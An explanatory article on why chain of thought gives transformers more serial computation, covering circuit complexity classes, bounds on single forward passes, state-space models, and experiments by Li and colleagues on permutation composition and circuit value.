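# Chain of thought as serial computation in transformers, compared with parallel sampling and diffusion

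## What chain of thought is, and what serial and parallel computation mean

A chain of thought is the text a language model writes and reads back before it gives its final answer. To multiply 17 by 24, a model may answer immediately, or it may first write that 17 × 20 is 340 and 17 × 4 is 68, then add them to get 408. Models answer many arithmetic and reasoning questions correctly more often when they write such steps, and the leading models now do so routinely.

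One explanation for why chain of thought helps is that the steps contain useful information, which a model can imitate from worked solutions in its training data. Another is that writing the steps gives the model more serial computation, in which each step builds on the result of the one before. This second explanation draws on complexity theory, the branch of computer science that classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them. It also raises the question of whether a model gets more serial computation from other methods, such as drawing many answers at once and taking a vote, or refining a noisy draft over many rounds as image generators do.

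### Tokens, layers and the forward pass

Nearly all large language models are transformers, a type of neural network that works on tokens (short pieces of text, often parts of words). A transformer turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers that also encodes the token's position) and sends the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer takes in and produces one vector per position.

*On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) divides a layer into two parts. First, attention mixes information between positions. The new vector at position i is a weighted sum, Σ αᵢⱼvⱼ, of vectors vⱼ from the positions j, and the weight αᵢⱼ is large when a "query" vector at i matches a "key" vector at j. In models that generate text, position i draws only on itself and earlier positions. A feed-forward network then transforms the vector at each position separately.

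A forward pass is one run of the input through all the layers. Within a layer, a graphics processor can compute all positions at the same time, because no position depends on another's output from that layer. The layers must run in order, since each needs the output of the one before it. Designers fix the number of layers before training, so a prompt of ten thousand tokens goes through as many layers as a prompt of ten. The longer prompt requires more computation, but the extra computation runs in parallel.

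After the last layer, the model turns the vector at the last position into a probability for every possible next token. It picks one, appends it to the input and runs again. This is called autoregressive generation. If TF is the function that maps a text to its next token, then xₙ₊₁ = TF(x₁, …, xₙ), xₙ₊₂ = TF(x₁, …, xₙ, xₙ₊₁), and so on. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) defines a chain of thought of T steps as T rounds of this process before the answer token.

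### From scratchpads to reinforcement learning

The practice dates from about 2021, when Maxwell Nye and colleagues trained language models to write intermediate results on a "scratchpad". In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues found that large models would write out their reasoning on a new question without such training if the prompt included a few worked examples ("few-shot" prompting). A few months later Takeshi Kojima and colleagues replaced the examples with the words "let's think step by step".

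Li and colleagues take this history as a clue that the form of a chain may matter as much as its content. A bare instruction to write steps helps, and other experiments in 2022 found that even worked examples with incorrect steps help. The clue is not very strong, because a model prompted with faulty examples can still write sound steps of its own, and the content of those steps may be what helps.

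Since 2024, developers have trained models directly to produce long chains of thought. OpenAI's o1 and, a few months later, DeepSeek's R1 were trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards good outcomes, such as a correct final answer, and so makes the chains that lead to them more likely. These chains can be thousands of tokens long. A current example is OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, whose users choose an effort level that controls how much it reasons before it answers. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, quotes three computer scientists, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song, who ran it at high effort and credit it with the main ideas of a new algorithm for minimum spanning trees (the sets of links with the lowest total weight that connect every point of a network). The algorithm is deterministic and its running time grows only in proportion to the size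 of the network, a combination researchers had sought for decades.

### Total work and serial depth

The total amount of computation a machine does is different from the amount that has to happen in order. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul et al., 2025) illustrates the difference with Sudoku. A solver can fill in many blanks of an easy puzzle independently, but in a hard puzzle each blank depends on others, so the solver has to work through a long chain of deductions.

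Sixty easy puzzles take a minute each, and one hard puzzle takes sixty one-minute deductions, each of which depends on the one before. The total work is sixty minutes in both cases, so a person working alone needs an hour for either. Sixty people working together can finish the easy puzzles in a minute, but they still need an hour for the hard one. Serial depth is the length of the longest chain of operations in which each needs the result of the one before. It is one minute for the easy puzzles and sixty minutes for the hard one.

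A computation with total work W and serial depth D takes p processors at least W/p steps and at least D steps, and a sensible schedule takes no more than about W/p + D. Adding processors reduces W/p but not D. Liu and colleagues criticize scaling research for usually reporting computation as a single count of operations, which treats width and depth as interchangeable.

Serial depth is a property of the method, though, and the same problem can have deep and shallow methods. Schoolbook addition works out the carries one at a time from right to left, so adding two 1,000-digit binary numbers takes a thousand steps in order. A shallower method finds all the carries at once. A carry reaches position i exactly when some lower position j has a 1 in both numbers and every position between j and i has a 1 in at least one of them. A machine can test that condition for every i and j at the same time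 and finish in a few steps, however long the numbers are.

A long procedure for solving a problem doesn't prove that the problem is serial. Proving that requires showing that every efficient method is deep, meaning that it has many steps that must run one after another. Complexity theorists use circuits to define "every method" precisely.

### The complexity classes

A circuit is a loop-free network of logic gates. Its size is the number of gates, which measures total work. Its depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output, which measures how many steps must happen in sequence. Each input length n has its own circuit, and the theory studies how size and depth must grow with n. The standard definitions also require that one simple procedure produce the circuits for all lengths. "Polynomial" size means that the number of gates is at most some fixed power of n.

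The limit on size matters as much as the limit on depth. Without a size limit, one could make any circuit shallow by listing every input whose answer is yes and comparing the actual input with all the entries at once. For 300-bit inputs, the list could need more entries than there are atoms in the observable universe. The same trade-off applies to neural networks. Liu and colleagues point out that a shallower network may have to be exponentially wider.

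| Class | Resources | A problem in the class |
|---|---|---|
| AC0 | Polynomial size, constant depth; AND and OR gates with any number of inputs | Adding two binary numbers |
| TC0 | As AC0, plus gates that take a majority vote | Parity: is the number of 1s odd? |
| NC1 | Polynomial size, depth proportional to log n; at most two inputs per gate | Evaluating a logical formula |
| NC | As NC1, but depth up to any fixed power of log n | Bipartite matching |
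| P | Polynomial time on an ordinary sequential computer | Evaluating an arbitrary circuit |

Each class contains the one above it. A majority gate outputs 1 when more than half of its inputs are 1. A circuit with these gates can count the 1s in its input at constant depth, and so decide parity. Mathematicians proved in the early 1980s that no AC0 circuit can decide parity. TC0 is the class closest to transformers, because under common assumptions a single forward pass can solve only problems in TC0.

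NC is the usual formal class for problems that parallelise well. For a million inputs, log₂ n is about 20, so a depth of log n, or even its square, is tiny compared with n. A problem can be known to be in P for decades before anyone proves that it is also in NC. In bipartite matching, for example, each person in one group names acceptable partners in another group, and the question is whether everyone can pair off. Ordinary algorithms solve this in polynomial time. *Bipartite matching is in NC!* (Aaronson, 2026) recounts that researchers found fast parallel methods in the 1980s, but these relied on random bits, and that Chatterjee, Ghosh, Gurjar, Raj and Thierauf posted a proof that the random bits are unnecessary only in June 2026.

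P-complete problems are much less likely to turn out to be in NC. A problem is P-complete if it is in P and every other problem in P can be translated into it by a procedure that is easy to parallelize. A fast parallel method for one P-complete problem would therefore give fast parallel methods for every problem in P, and NC would equal P. An inherently serial problem is one that is in P but not in NC, so if the two classes differ, every P-complete problem is inherently serial.

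Some P-complete problems look very simple. Liu and colleagues give the example of Rule 110, in which each cell in a row is on or off and eight fixed rules determine the next row. They conclude that nobody can find the state of a cell in row N without simulating each step in sequence. That is a little stronger than P-completeness warrants. If NC ≠ P, no family of standard polynomial-size circuits can compute the answer at a depth of a fixed power of log N, but a method that needs only the square root of N steps could still exist. P-completeness also concerns the hardest instances, and Liu and colleagues concede that a parallel method may solve most cases that come up in practice or give a good enough approximation.

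### Two running examples

Two problems recur in the theory and experiments on chain of thought. The first is the S5 word problem, which gives a list of n rearrangements of five objects in a row and asks for the single rearrangement that has the same effect as applying all n in order. S5 is the set of all 120 rearrangements (permutations) of five objects, together with the rule for composing them.

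Composing n moves one after another takes n − 1 steps. But composition is associative, so a machine can compose the first move with the second, the third with the fourth, and so on at the same time, then combine the results in pairs again. A thousand moves take ten rounds instead of 999 steps. The problem is therefore in NC1, and the open question is whether constant depth would be enough.

A constant-depth method for the S5 word problem probably does not exist. The problem is complete for NC1, so such a method would yield one for everything in NC1. David Barrington proved this completeness in the 1980s by translating a logical formula into a list of permutations. The list composes to the identity (nothing moves) if the formula is false, and to a fixed cycle of all five objects if it is true. Suppose the lists for A and B give cycles α and β when A and B are true. The list for "A and B" then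 joins the list for α, the list for β, a list for the inverse of α and a list for the inverse of β. If A is false, both α lists give the identity and β cancels with its inverse. If B is false, α cancels in the same way. If both are true, the result is αβα⁻¹β⁻¹, and in S5 one can choose α and β so that this is again a cycle of all five objects. Each AND multiplies the length by four, so a formula of depth proportional to log n becomes a list of polynomial length. The construction fails with four objects, and the corresponding problem lies in TC0.

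The circuit value problem is harder. The task is to find the output of a logic circuit, given a description of the circuit and the values of its inputs. A sequential computer evaluates the gates in order. A parallel machine can evaluate a shallow circuit quickly, level by level, but in some circuits each gate depends on the one before it. The problem is P-complete because any program that runs in polynomial time can be converted into a circuit of polynomial size, so a fast parallel method for evaluating arbitrary circuits would speed up every such program.

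Combining steps in pairs does not help with the circuit value problem, because too much information passes from one step to the next. The shell game has only 120 possible states, so a small table can describe the combined effect of any run of moves. When the intermediate results fill n bits, a table for the combined effect of two steps can need 2ⁿ entries. If the conjecture about TC0 is right, the S5 word problem needs depth that grows with the input, but growth like log n is enough. The circuit value problem is inherently serial if NC ≠ P. Li and colleagues use "inherently serial" more loosely, for both problems.

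### Whether the conjectures still stand

AC0 is provably smaller than TC0, but TC0 ≠ NC1 and NC ≠ P are conjectures. Most claims that one kind of model can solve a problem another cannot depend on one of these conjectures. If TC0 equalled NC1, constant-depth circuits could follow the shell game. If NC equalled P, no problem would be inherently serial.

Both conjectures have wide support among complexity theorists, but such support has been an unreliable guide in 2026. In October OpenAI released a proof that the exponential-time hypothesis is false. The hypothesis held that every algorithm for 3-SAT, a standard problem about satisfying logical formulas, needs time 2ᶜⁿ for some constant c > 0. Researchers had derived many other hardness results from it (Lance Fortnow, *The Exponential Time Refutation*, Computational Complexity, 2026). Earlier that month OpenAI had published 722 manuscripts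 on open problems in mathematics. Fortnow's *Open No More* (2026) highlights a proof of the unique games conjecture and a proof that random bits add no power to computations with very little memory. His *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) catalogues forty groups of results in theoretical computer science, and none of the titles concerns whether TC0 equals NC1 or whether NC equals P.

On 23 November, Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs that VP ≠ VNP, the result that sounds closest to TC0 ≠ NC1 and NC ≠ P. Algebraic circuits have gates that add and multiply numbers instead of combining true and false. The theorem is that no algebraic circuits of polynomial size compute the permanent of a matrix, which is the determinant with all its minus signs changed to plus. In Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), Fortnow explains that this does not carry over to logic gates, because algebraic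 circuits could be much weaker than Boolean ones and the proof supplies no technique for separating the traditional complexity classes. TC0 ≠ NC1 and NC ≠ P are both separations of traditional classes.

For NC ≠ P there is a more direct check. According to the same Computational Complexity post, the Boolean counterpart of VP ≠ VNP would be that no polynomial-size circuits of depth proportional to (log n)² compute the functions in #P, which count the solutions of NP problems. That remains unproved. Now suppose someone had shown that a problem in P has no polynomial-size circuits with depth a power of log n. Any yes-or-no problem in P is also a counting problem whose count is 1 or 0, so the Boolean counterpart would follow at once. Nobody, then, had such a proof in late November. (This settles the status of the stronger form of NC ≠ P, in which the circuits for different lengths need not come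 from one procedure.)

Whether everything in P parallelises is a separate question from P versus NP, and a proof that P ≠ NP would leave it open. P versus NP was still unsolved on 3 December, when Fortnow wrote in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that the field has no good approach to it.

TC0 ≠ NC1 and NC ≠ P therefore both appear to be open in early December 2026. The evidence for them is largely that decades of work have found no shallow circuits for the hard problems, and the exponential-time hypothesis had much the same kind of support before it was refuted. Aaronson's confidence in the larger separations has changed little this year. He reports lowering his confidence in P ≠ NP from 97% to 95% after the refutation, then raising it to 96% after the VP ≠ VNP result.

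No AC0 circuit can solve the shell game, and the proof doesn't depend on any conjecture. If each 1 in a string of bits stands for swapping the first two objects and each 0 for no move, the two objects end up swapped exactly when the number of 1s is odd. Any circuit for the S5 word problem can therefore also decide parity, which is impossible in AC0.

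## Why one forward pass has limited serial depth

In one forward pass of a transformer that generates text, results move up through the layers and across from earlier positions to later ones, but never back down. Suppose a model has worked out at layer 20 where the objects are after the first hundred moves of a shell game. Layers 21 and up can use that result at that position and every later one, but layers 1 to 20 can't use it at any position. Each layer can therefore add at most one step to a chain of dependent results, whichever positions the chain passes through. A longer input adds no layers, so it doesn't allow a longer chain.

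The serial depth of a recurrent neural network (RNN), an older design, grows with the input. An RNN reads one token at a time and updates a state vector, hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, xₜ), so the first token's effect on the final state passes through f once for every token that follows. For the S5 word problem, the state only has to record which of the 120 arrangements the objects are in, and f applies the next move. The disadvantage is speed, because an RNN can't process token 1,000 until it has processed the 999 before it, while a transformer in training processes every position of a text at once.

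The number of layers alone doesn't determine a transformer's serial depth, because a single layer could require many sequential steps. Attention, for example, adds up as many weighted vectors as there are positions, and a long sum could take a long chain of additions. To rule this out, theorists translate each layer into a circuit and measure the circuit's depth.

### A circuit for each layer

In *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) proved that one pass through a transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve only problems in TC0. Their main assumption is that every value inside the model has at most c log n bits, where n is the number of input tokens and c is a constant. That is enough to identify any position in the input, but not to pack the whole input into one vector. Some earlier proofs that transformers can carry out any computation assumed infinite precision.

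The proof needs two kinds of circuit, the first of which is a lookup table. A function of c log n bits has only 2^(c log n) = nᶜ possible inputs, so a circuit can list them all and still have polynomial size. The circuit has three levels: NOT gates, then one AND gate to detect each possible input, then OR gates that produce the output. A lookup table can replace any step that uses a fixed number of values, including a multiplication, a division or the whole feed-forward network at one position.

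A lookup table can't add up values from all n positions, because together they have too many bits. But circuits with majority gates can add n numbers at constant depth, a result that long predates transformers. Call that depth s. One layer then requires:

- a table that scores how well each pair of positions matches (depth 3);
- a sum of the scores, to normalize them (depth s);
- a table that multiplies each vector by its weight (depth 3);
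- a sum of the weighted vectors (depth s);
- a table for the feed-forward network (depth 3).

The circuit does each step for all positions at the same time, so a layer has depth 9 + 2s. Turning the tokens into vectors at the start takes 3 more levels, so a transformer with L layers becomes a circuit of depth 3 + (9 + 2s)L, in which the input length n does not appear. Only the sums need majority gates, which is why the class is TC0 and not AC0.

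Most of the paper's technical work shows that one simple procedure can produce the circuits for every input length. Without that condition, the bound would be hard to interpret, because a family of unrelated circuits can "solve" even undecidable problems by storing the right answer for each length.

If TC0 ≠ NC1, no such transformer can solve the S5 word problem at every length in one pass. The same holds for the circuit value problem under the weaker assumption that TC0 ≠ P, though Kolaitis and Sengupta point out that even this is unproved. The theorem covers only a single pass, and Merrill and Sabharwal note that it does not apply to a model that conditions on its own earlier output.

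### Precision and rounding

Real models store numbers in a fixed number of bits, often 16 or 32, however long the input is. Li and colleagues proved a tighter bound for this case, showing that a transformer with constant precision and a fixed number of layers can solve only problems in AC0. Such a model must therefore fail at parity and the S5 word problem on long enough inputs, even if TC0 turns out to equal NC1.

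The proof has to account for rounding. Merrill and Sabharwal's circuits add all n numbers exactly and round once at the end, whereas a processor rounds after each addition, so the order of the additions can change its result. With two significant digits, 100 + 4 rounds to 100. Adding ten 4s to 100 one at a time leaves 100, but adding the 4s together first gives 40 and a total of 140. The shallow circuits for addition rely on regrouping the terms, so their result can differ from the processor's.

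Li and colleagues instead treat the running total as a machine with finitely many states, one for each number it can represent. Rounded addition preserves order, so if one total is at least as large as another, it still is after the same number is added to both. Tracking parity requires an input that swaps the states "even" and "odd", but an order-preserving update can't swap any two states. By a classical theorem, AC0 circuits can simulate machines that lack such cycles.

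Constant precision describes real hardware more literally, but as the input grows, an even attention weight of 1/n eventually rounds to zero, so the model can no longer spread its attention evenly over the text. This is one reason many theorists prefer logarithmic precision. At practical lengths the two assumptions are close, because log n is still small. With logarithmic precision and rounding after every addition, Li and colleagues recover the TC0 bound for fixed-point numbers. They leave open the case of floating-point numbers, which real models use.

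*Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (Svete, Merrill and colleagues, 2026) suggests that most other details of the model matter little. It studies transformers whose input comes with a polynomial number of blank tokens to compute on. With a fixed number of layers, these transformers solve exactly the problems in AC0 if precision is constant and exactly those in TC0 if it grows with log n. Wider vectors, still higher precision or a different form of attention do not expand what they can solve, provided each position has enough bits to encode where it is. More depth does. If the model repeats a block of layers (log n)ᵏ times, it matches threshold circuits of depth (log n)ᵏ, and larger values of k cover more of NC without going beyond it.

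### State-space models and the parallelism tradeoff

State-space models such as S4 and Mamba update a state at every token, as an RNN does, but train in parallel like a transformer. The update is hᵢ = Aᵢhᵢ₋₁ + Bᵢxᵢ, where Aᵢ and Bᵢ are matrices. Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024), in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, showed that this recurrence does not take S4 and Mamba beyond TC0.

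The state update in S4 and Mamba is linear, so it unrolls into a sum whose terms can be computed in parallel: hᵢ = Σⱼ (Aᵢ ⋯ Aⱼ₊₁)Bⱼxⱼ. In S4 the matrix A is the same at every step, so the product in parentheses is a power of A. In Mamba the matrices are diagonal, so the product only requires multiplying ordinary numbers. Constant-depth threshold circuits can compute both. An RNN applies a nonlinear function at every update, so its steps can't be unrolled this way and the argument doesn't apply to it.

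The same paper reports training models on the word problem for A5, the group of 60 even permutations of five objects. This problem is also complete for NC1. One-layer RNNs learned it at every length tested, while transformers, S4 and Mamba needed more layers as the sequences got longer. This fits the theory, but these three architectures also needed more layers for a different 60-element group, whose word problem is in TC0. The experiment may therefore partly measure how hard a shallow solution is to learn, rather than whether one exists.

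Merrill and Sabharwal speculated in 2022 that the limit extends beyond transformers. Under their "parallelism tradeoff", any architecture that parallelizes as well as the transformer will face similar restrictions. Since training at large scale depends on parallelism, any very large model may face them too.

More recent work indicates that how much deeper the circuits must be depends on what the model has to keep track of. *Why Are Linear RNNs More Parallelizable?* (Merrill, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) analyses newer linear models, including DeltaNet and RWKV-7, whose matrices are not diagonal. These models can solve the S5 word problem, so they probably exceed TC0. Yet for inputs of 64,000 to a million tokens, the circuits for any linear RNN need to be only about three times as deep as those for a transformer, counting gates with two inputs. Nonlinear RNNs are much harder to parallelize.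 With logarithmic precision, they probably need depth proportional to (log n)², or 256 to 400 at those lengths, compared with 16 to 20 for a transformer. With much higher precision, they can solve P-complete problems, and if NC ≠ P, no circuit of polylogarithmic depth can simulate them.

| Architecture | Hardest problems it can solve in one pass | Circuit depth with two-input gates |
|---|---|---|
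| Transformer, S4, Mamba | Within TC0 | log n |
| DeltaNet, RWKV-7 | NC1-complete and slightly harder | Slightly more than log n |
| Nonlinear RNN, logarithmic precision | Complete for logarithmic memory | Probably (log n)² |
| Nonlinear RNN, polynomial precision | P-complete | More than any power of log n, if NC ≠ P |

Their experiments mostly agree with this ranking. The team trained models on products of up to 100 small matrices and tested them on products of up to 300. DeltaNet, RWKV-7 and the nonlinear RNN kept most of their accuracy, but the transformer did not. On a task of following a path through a graph, only the nonlinear RNN stayed close to perfect at sizes beyond those in training. However, all the models did well at the sizes they had trained on, so an asymptotic limit is a poor guide to performance on short inputs.

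### What the bound means for inputs of real size

The TC0 theorem applies to one fixed model that must answer correctly on every input, however long. Merrill and Sabharwal noted in 2022 that it doesn't rule out a transformer solving hard problems on short inputs. Every real model has a maximum input length, so the practical question is how many layers a model needs for inputs of a given length.

A transformer needs surprisingly few layers to solve the S5 word problem. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, showed that a transformer with 4⌈log₂ n⌉ + 5 layers can follow any system with a fixed number of states through n updates. It combines the updates in pairs, using four layers for each round, so every four extra layers double the length it can handle. By the formula, 32 layers are enough for 64 S5 moves and 80 layers for about 262,000.

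They then tested how many layers a model needs to learn the task in training. They trained transformers of 6 to 24 layers on 100 million A5 sequences and recorded the longest prefix on which the best model of each depth was at least 95% accurate. The fit was d = 4.8 log₂ n − 15.8, where d is the number of layers and n is the prefix length, so each doubling of the length required about five more layers, close to the four in the theory. According to this fit, 6 layers handle about 23 moves and 24 layers about 310. Increasing the width helped far less, adding only about seven moves per doubling of the vector width in 6-layer models.

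These models were trained only on this task, so the result shows that gradient descent can find a solution of about the right depth, but it doesn't show that a general-purpose language model contains one. Similarly, *Knee-Deep in C-RASP* (2025) proves that, at fixed precision, deeper transformers can solve problems that shallower ones cannot, and its theory closely predicted the depth that trained models needed.

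Merrill and Sabharwal's second example is graph connectivity, which means deciding whether a network contains a path from one point to another. For n points, 2⌈log₂ n⌉ + 18 layers are enough. They calculate that 32 layers can handle 128 points and 80 layers can handle 2.1 billion. The number of layers grows this slowly because a path of at most 2m links from i to j exists exactly when some midpoint k lies within m links of both, so each round of checking midpoints doubles the distance covered. A looped model in *Learning to Extrapolate in Depth with Looped Transformers* (2026) triples the distance with every loop.

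The larger figure is impractical because the total work this method requires becomes too large long before the method reaches its depth limit. The construction checks every midpoint for every pair of points at the same time, which takes n³ blank tokens, or about two million for 128 points and about 10²⁸ for 2.1 billion.

The objection that real inputs are short is therefore strong for problems like S5, where steps combine in pairs, but weaker for the circuit value problem. If NC ≠ P, no transformer whose depth grows like a fixed power of log n can solve that problem at every length. *The Parallelism Tradeoff* describes a transformer that evaluates a circuit written out in its input, using two layers for each level of the circuit. With that method, an 80-layer model can evaluate circuits up to 40 levels deep. Adding four layers would double the number of moves it could follow in a shell game,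 but would raise the circuit limit only to 42 levels.

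## How writing tokens lengthens the computation

Within one forward pass, layers 1 to 20 can't use layer 20's output. A model gets around this by turning the final layer's output vector into a token and appending that token to its input, where layer 1 can use it on the next pass. Every layer can then do further work on a result that took all the layers to compute.

Each written token can therefore add a full pass through the layers to the longest chain of dependent steps. A model with L layers that writes T tokens can do up to about L × T layer steps in sequence. With 96 layers and 32,768 tokens, that is 3,145,728 steps. If the same model reads a finished text of 32,768 tokens in one pass, it does a similar amount of total work, but the longest chain is 96 steps.

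L × T is an upper limit on serial depth. A model that lists the capitals of ten countries runs at least ten passes in order, but no capital depends on the one before, so ten copies of the model could find them at the same time. Serial depth approaches L × T only when each token depends on earlier ones in a way that takes all L layers to compute.

Liu and colleagues distinguish an architecture from a model, which they define as an architecture plus a procedure for running it. A transformer that answers in one pass stays within TC0, but with the same weights it can go beyond TC0 when it runs repeatedly on its own output, assuming that TC0 is smaller than P.

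Feeding results back makes an RNN slow to train, but chain of thought mostly avoids this slowdown. If the training text already contains a chain, the model processes all of it in one pass, and the training procedure scores the predictions at every position at once. Whoever wrote the chain has already done the serial work. The passes must run one after another only when the model writes its own chain, as it does in use and in reinforcement learning.

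### How much a token can hold

The path from the top layer back to the bottom is narrow. A choice among 200,000 tokens carries at most log₂ 200,000 ≈ 17.6 bits. A vector of 12,288 numbers at 16 bits each has room for 196,608 bits, about 11,000 times as many. Later positions can still attend to the vectors that earlier passes left behind, but a layer can only read vectors from the layer just below it. Only the token starts again from the bottom. (Some experimental models feed back a whole vector instead of a token.)

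How much this matters depends on the size of the intermediate results. The state of a shell game is one of 120 arrangements and takes less than 7 bits to record, so one token could hold it. A 1,000-digit number takes about 3,322 bits, so a model needs at least 189 tokens to write it down, however quickly it could compute the number internally.

The tokens also accumulate, and attention can reach any of them. A chain of 32,768 tokens can hold up to about 577,000 bits. An RNN, by contrast, has to fit everything it will need later into a fixed-size state that it overwrites at each step. *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* (2025) compares the tokens to a program's variables, which store values under names so that later lines can look them up. A transformer can do this lookup by matching queries with keys.

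### One token for each logic gate

Li and colleagues proved a theorem about this mechanism. If circuits with T(n) gates solve a problem on inputs of length n, where T is any polynomial, then transformers with a fixed number of layers and constant precision can solve it with a chain of about T(n) tokens. Their vectors have to grow only in proportion to log n, so that they can encode each position. Every problem in P has circuits of polynomial size, so chains of polynomial length are enough for all of P, including the circuit value problem. Without a chain, the same transformers can solve only problems in AC0.

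The proof builds a transformer with two layers and a vocabulary of two tokens, 0 and 1. The input bits occupy positions 1 to n. The model then writes the output of one gate at a time, with each gate coming after the gates that feed it.

To compute gate i, the model has to know what kind of gate it is and where its inputs are. The position encoding, the part of a vector that depends only on where the token is in the text, supplies this information. At position i − 1 it contains that position's own number in binary, the positions a and b of the two inputs to gate i, and a bit c that is 1 for an AND gate and 0 for a NOT gate. (AND and NOT are enough to build any circuit.) The pass then goes as follows:

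1. Attention in the first layer uses a as its query and each position's own number as its key, and copies the token at position a.
2. Attention in the second layer does the same for position b.
3. The second feed-forward network computes relu(1 − xₐ − c) + relu(xₐ + x_b + c − 2), where relu turns negative numbers into 0.
4. The model writes the result as its next token.

When c is 0, the formula computes NOT, giving 1 − xₐ. When c is 1, it computes AND, giving 1 only if both inputs are 1.

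Take a circuit with three inputs and four gates. Gate 4 is x₁ AND x₂, gate 5 is NOT gate 4, gate 6 is gate 5 AND x₃, and gate 7 is NOT gate 6. The input is 1, 0, 1.

| Pass ends at position | Gate to compute | Values fetched | Formula | Token written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4: x₁ AND x₂ | 1 and 0 | relu(−1) + relu(0) | 0 |
| 4 | 5: NOT gate 4 | 0 | relu(1) + 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 6: gate 5 AND x₃ | 1 and 1 | relu(−1) + relu(1) | 1 |
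| 6 | 7: NOT gate 6 | 1 | relu(0) + 0 | 0 |

The text grows from 101 to 1010110, and the last token is the answer. Each gate needs the previous gate's output, but two layers are enough because each output is fed back into the first layer before the next gate is computed. Li and colleagues describe this as resetting the depth of the intermediate result to zero. A chain of 1,000 such gates would take 1,000 tokens and the same two layers, while the one-pass method in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* would need 2,000 layers.

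The lookup in steps 1 and 2 has to be exact, or the model would mix in values from other gates, and at constant precision it has only a few bits to work with. The construction solves this with overflow. Let B be the largest number the model can represent, so that sums above B stay at B and sums below −B stay at −B. Attention compares two position numbers one binary digit at a time, starting from a score of 0. For each digit, the score rises by B if the digits match and falls by B if they differ, and then it falls by B in either case. A match therefore returns a score of 0 to 0. The first mismatch takes the score to −B, and it ends every later digit at −B too, because a match only raises it to 0 before it falls again. The right position ends with a score of 0 and all the others with −B. Attention weights depend on the exponential of the score, which is 1 for the right position and rounds to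 0 for the rest. Numbers from −3.75 to 3.75 in steps of 0.25 are precise enough for this.

The construction needs only one bit per token, so a transformer can solve every problem in P even though each token carries little information. This limit can still make the chain longer.

### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem shows that suitable weights exist, but training may not find them. The construction also stores the circuit in the position encodings, and because each input length has its own circuit, each needs its own transformer. A language model uses one set of weights for all lengths and has to infer the next step from the text. Much of the difficulty of reasoning is in choosing the steps, and the theorem assumes they have already been chosen.

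Computing one gate per token is also slow. A circuit with a million gates but only ten levels would take a million tokens, although a parallel machine could evaluate it in ten rounds. Real models have much wider vectors than the construction needs, and a second theorem by Li and colleagues covers wider vectors. With logarithmic precision and vectors of polynomial width, a chain of T steps is as powerful as a circuit of about T gates in which each gate can itself be an entire TC0 circuit. A single step can therefore include anything that one forward pass can do, as long as the result fits into a token. When the number of steps is any fixed power of n, widening the vectors from logarithmic to polynomial size strictly increases what the model can solve. The number of steps also matters, and *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2024) relates it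 to the classes of problems the model can solve.

These results all use circuits, but other proofs consider how much information the positions can pass to one another. According to *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables*, Chen and colleagues (2024) used this approach to show that composition tasks with more steps than the model has layers are exponentially harder for a transformer, and that chain of thought can make them exponentially easier.

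### A shell game, written out

For the S5 word problem, the natural chain is the list of running products. Write a move as five digits that give the old place of each object in the new row. The move 23145 puts the second object first, the third object second and the first object third, and leaves the other two where they are. Starting from ABCDE, four moves give:

| Move | Arrangement written |
|---|---|
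| 23145 | BCADE |
| 23415 | CADBE |
| 51432 | ECBDA |
| 21345 | CEBDA |

The model needs only the row above and the current move to write each row. There are 120 arrangements and 120 moves, so each step has 14,400 possible cases. That number stays the same however many moves there are, so a fixed number of layers can handle every step. The same reasoning applies to any system with a fixed number of states, and Li and colleagues prove that a chain whose length is proportional to the input is enough to simulate any such system.

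A model with enough layers can follow a shell game faster without a chain, by combining the moves in pairs and answering immediately. If NC ≠ P, the circuit value problem has no such shortcut, and lengthening the chain for larger circuits is much more practical than enlarging the network.

### Tests on four problems

Li and colleagues tested the theory by training small transformers from scratch on four tasks:

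- **Modular addition:** add a list of numbers and give the remainder after division by 2 or by 7.
- **Permutation composition:** the S5 shell game, with each permutation spelled out as five digits between brackets.
- **Iterated squaring:** square a number repeatedly, keeping only the remainder after division by a prime p below 1,000. For p = 997 and a starting value of 2, the results are 4, 16, 256 and 731.
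- **Circuit value:** give the output of the last gate in a random circuit described in the input.

Modular addition is in TC0, so shallow models should be able to do it without a chain. The other three tasks are thought to be serial. The team trained a new model for each combination of layer count and problem length. Every model used vectors of 512 numbers and trained for a million steps, with 64 new examples per step.

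The simplest comparison would be between models trained to give only the answer and models trained to write the intermediate results first. If the models with chains did better, the reason might be extra labels rather than extra serial computation, because a training example with a chain contains the correct value of every intermediate result as well as the final answer.

The third setting, called "hint", controls for this. Hint models also learn to output the running results, but at the input positions. For the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 modulo 7, the running sums are 1, 3, 6, 3, 1, 0, and a hint model learns to output the second 3 at the position where it reads the 4. It gets the labels that a chain would provide, but it computes all the running sums in the same pass, and none of them becomes an input to a later pass.

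Models trained to answer directly did badly almost everywhere:

| Task | Layers | Accuracy at the shortest length | Accuracy at longer lengths | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition modulo 2 | 1–3 | 51–100% (7 numbers) | 48–51% (15–127) | 50% |
| Addition modulo 7 | 1–3 | 13–15% (7 numbers) | 13–17% (15–127) | 14% |
| Permutation composition | 1–12 | 72–100% (3 permutations) | 20–23% (6–36) | 20% |
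| Iterated squaring | 1–12 | 19–57% (up to 6 squarings) | 10–27% (up to 14–126) | Hundreds of possible answers |
| Circuit value | 1–12 | 100% (7 gates) | 59–100% (15–63) | About 50% |

On permutation composition, even the 12-layer models, which composed three permutations perfectly, fell to chance at six (20%, because the score is for single digits from 1 to 5). With a chain, models with more than a few layers solved all three of the tasks thought to be serial. The chain always beat both other settings on these tasks, and its lead was largest in the shallowest models.

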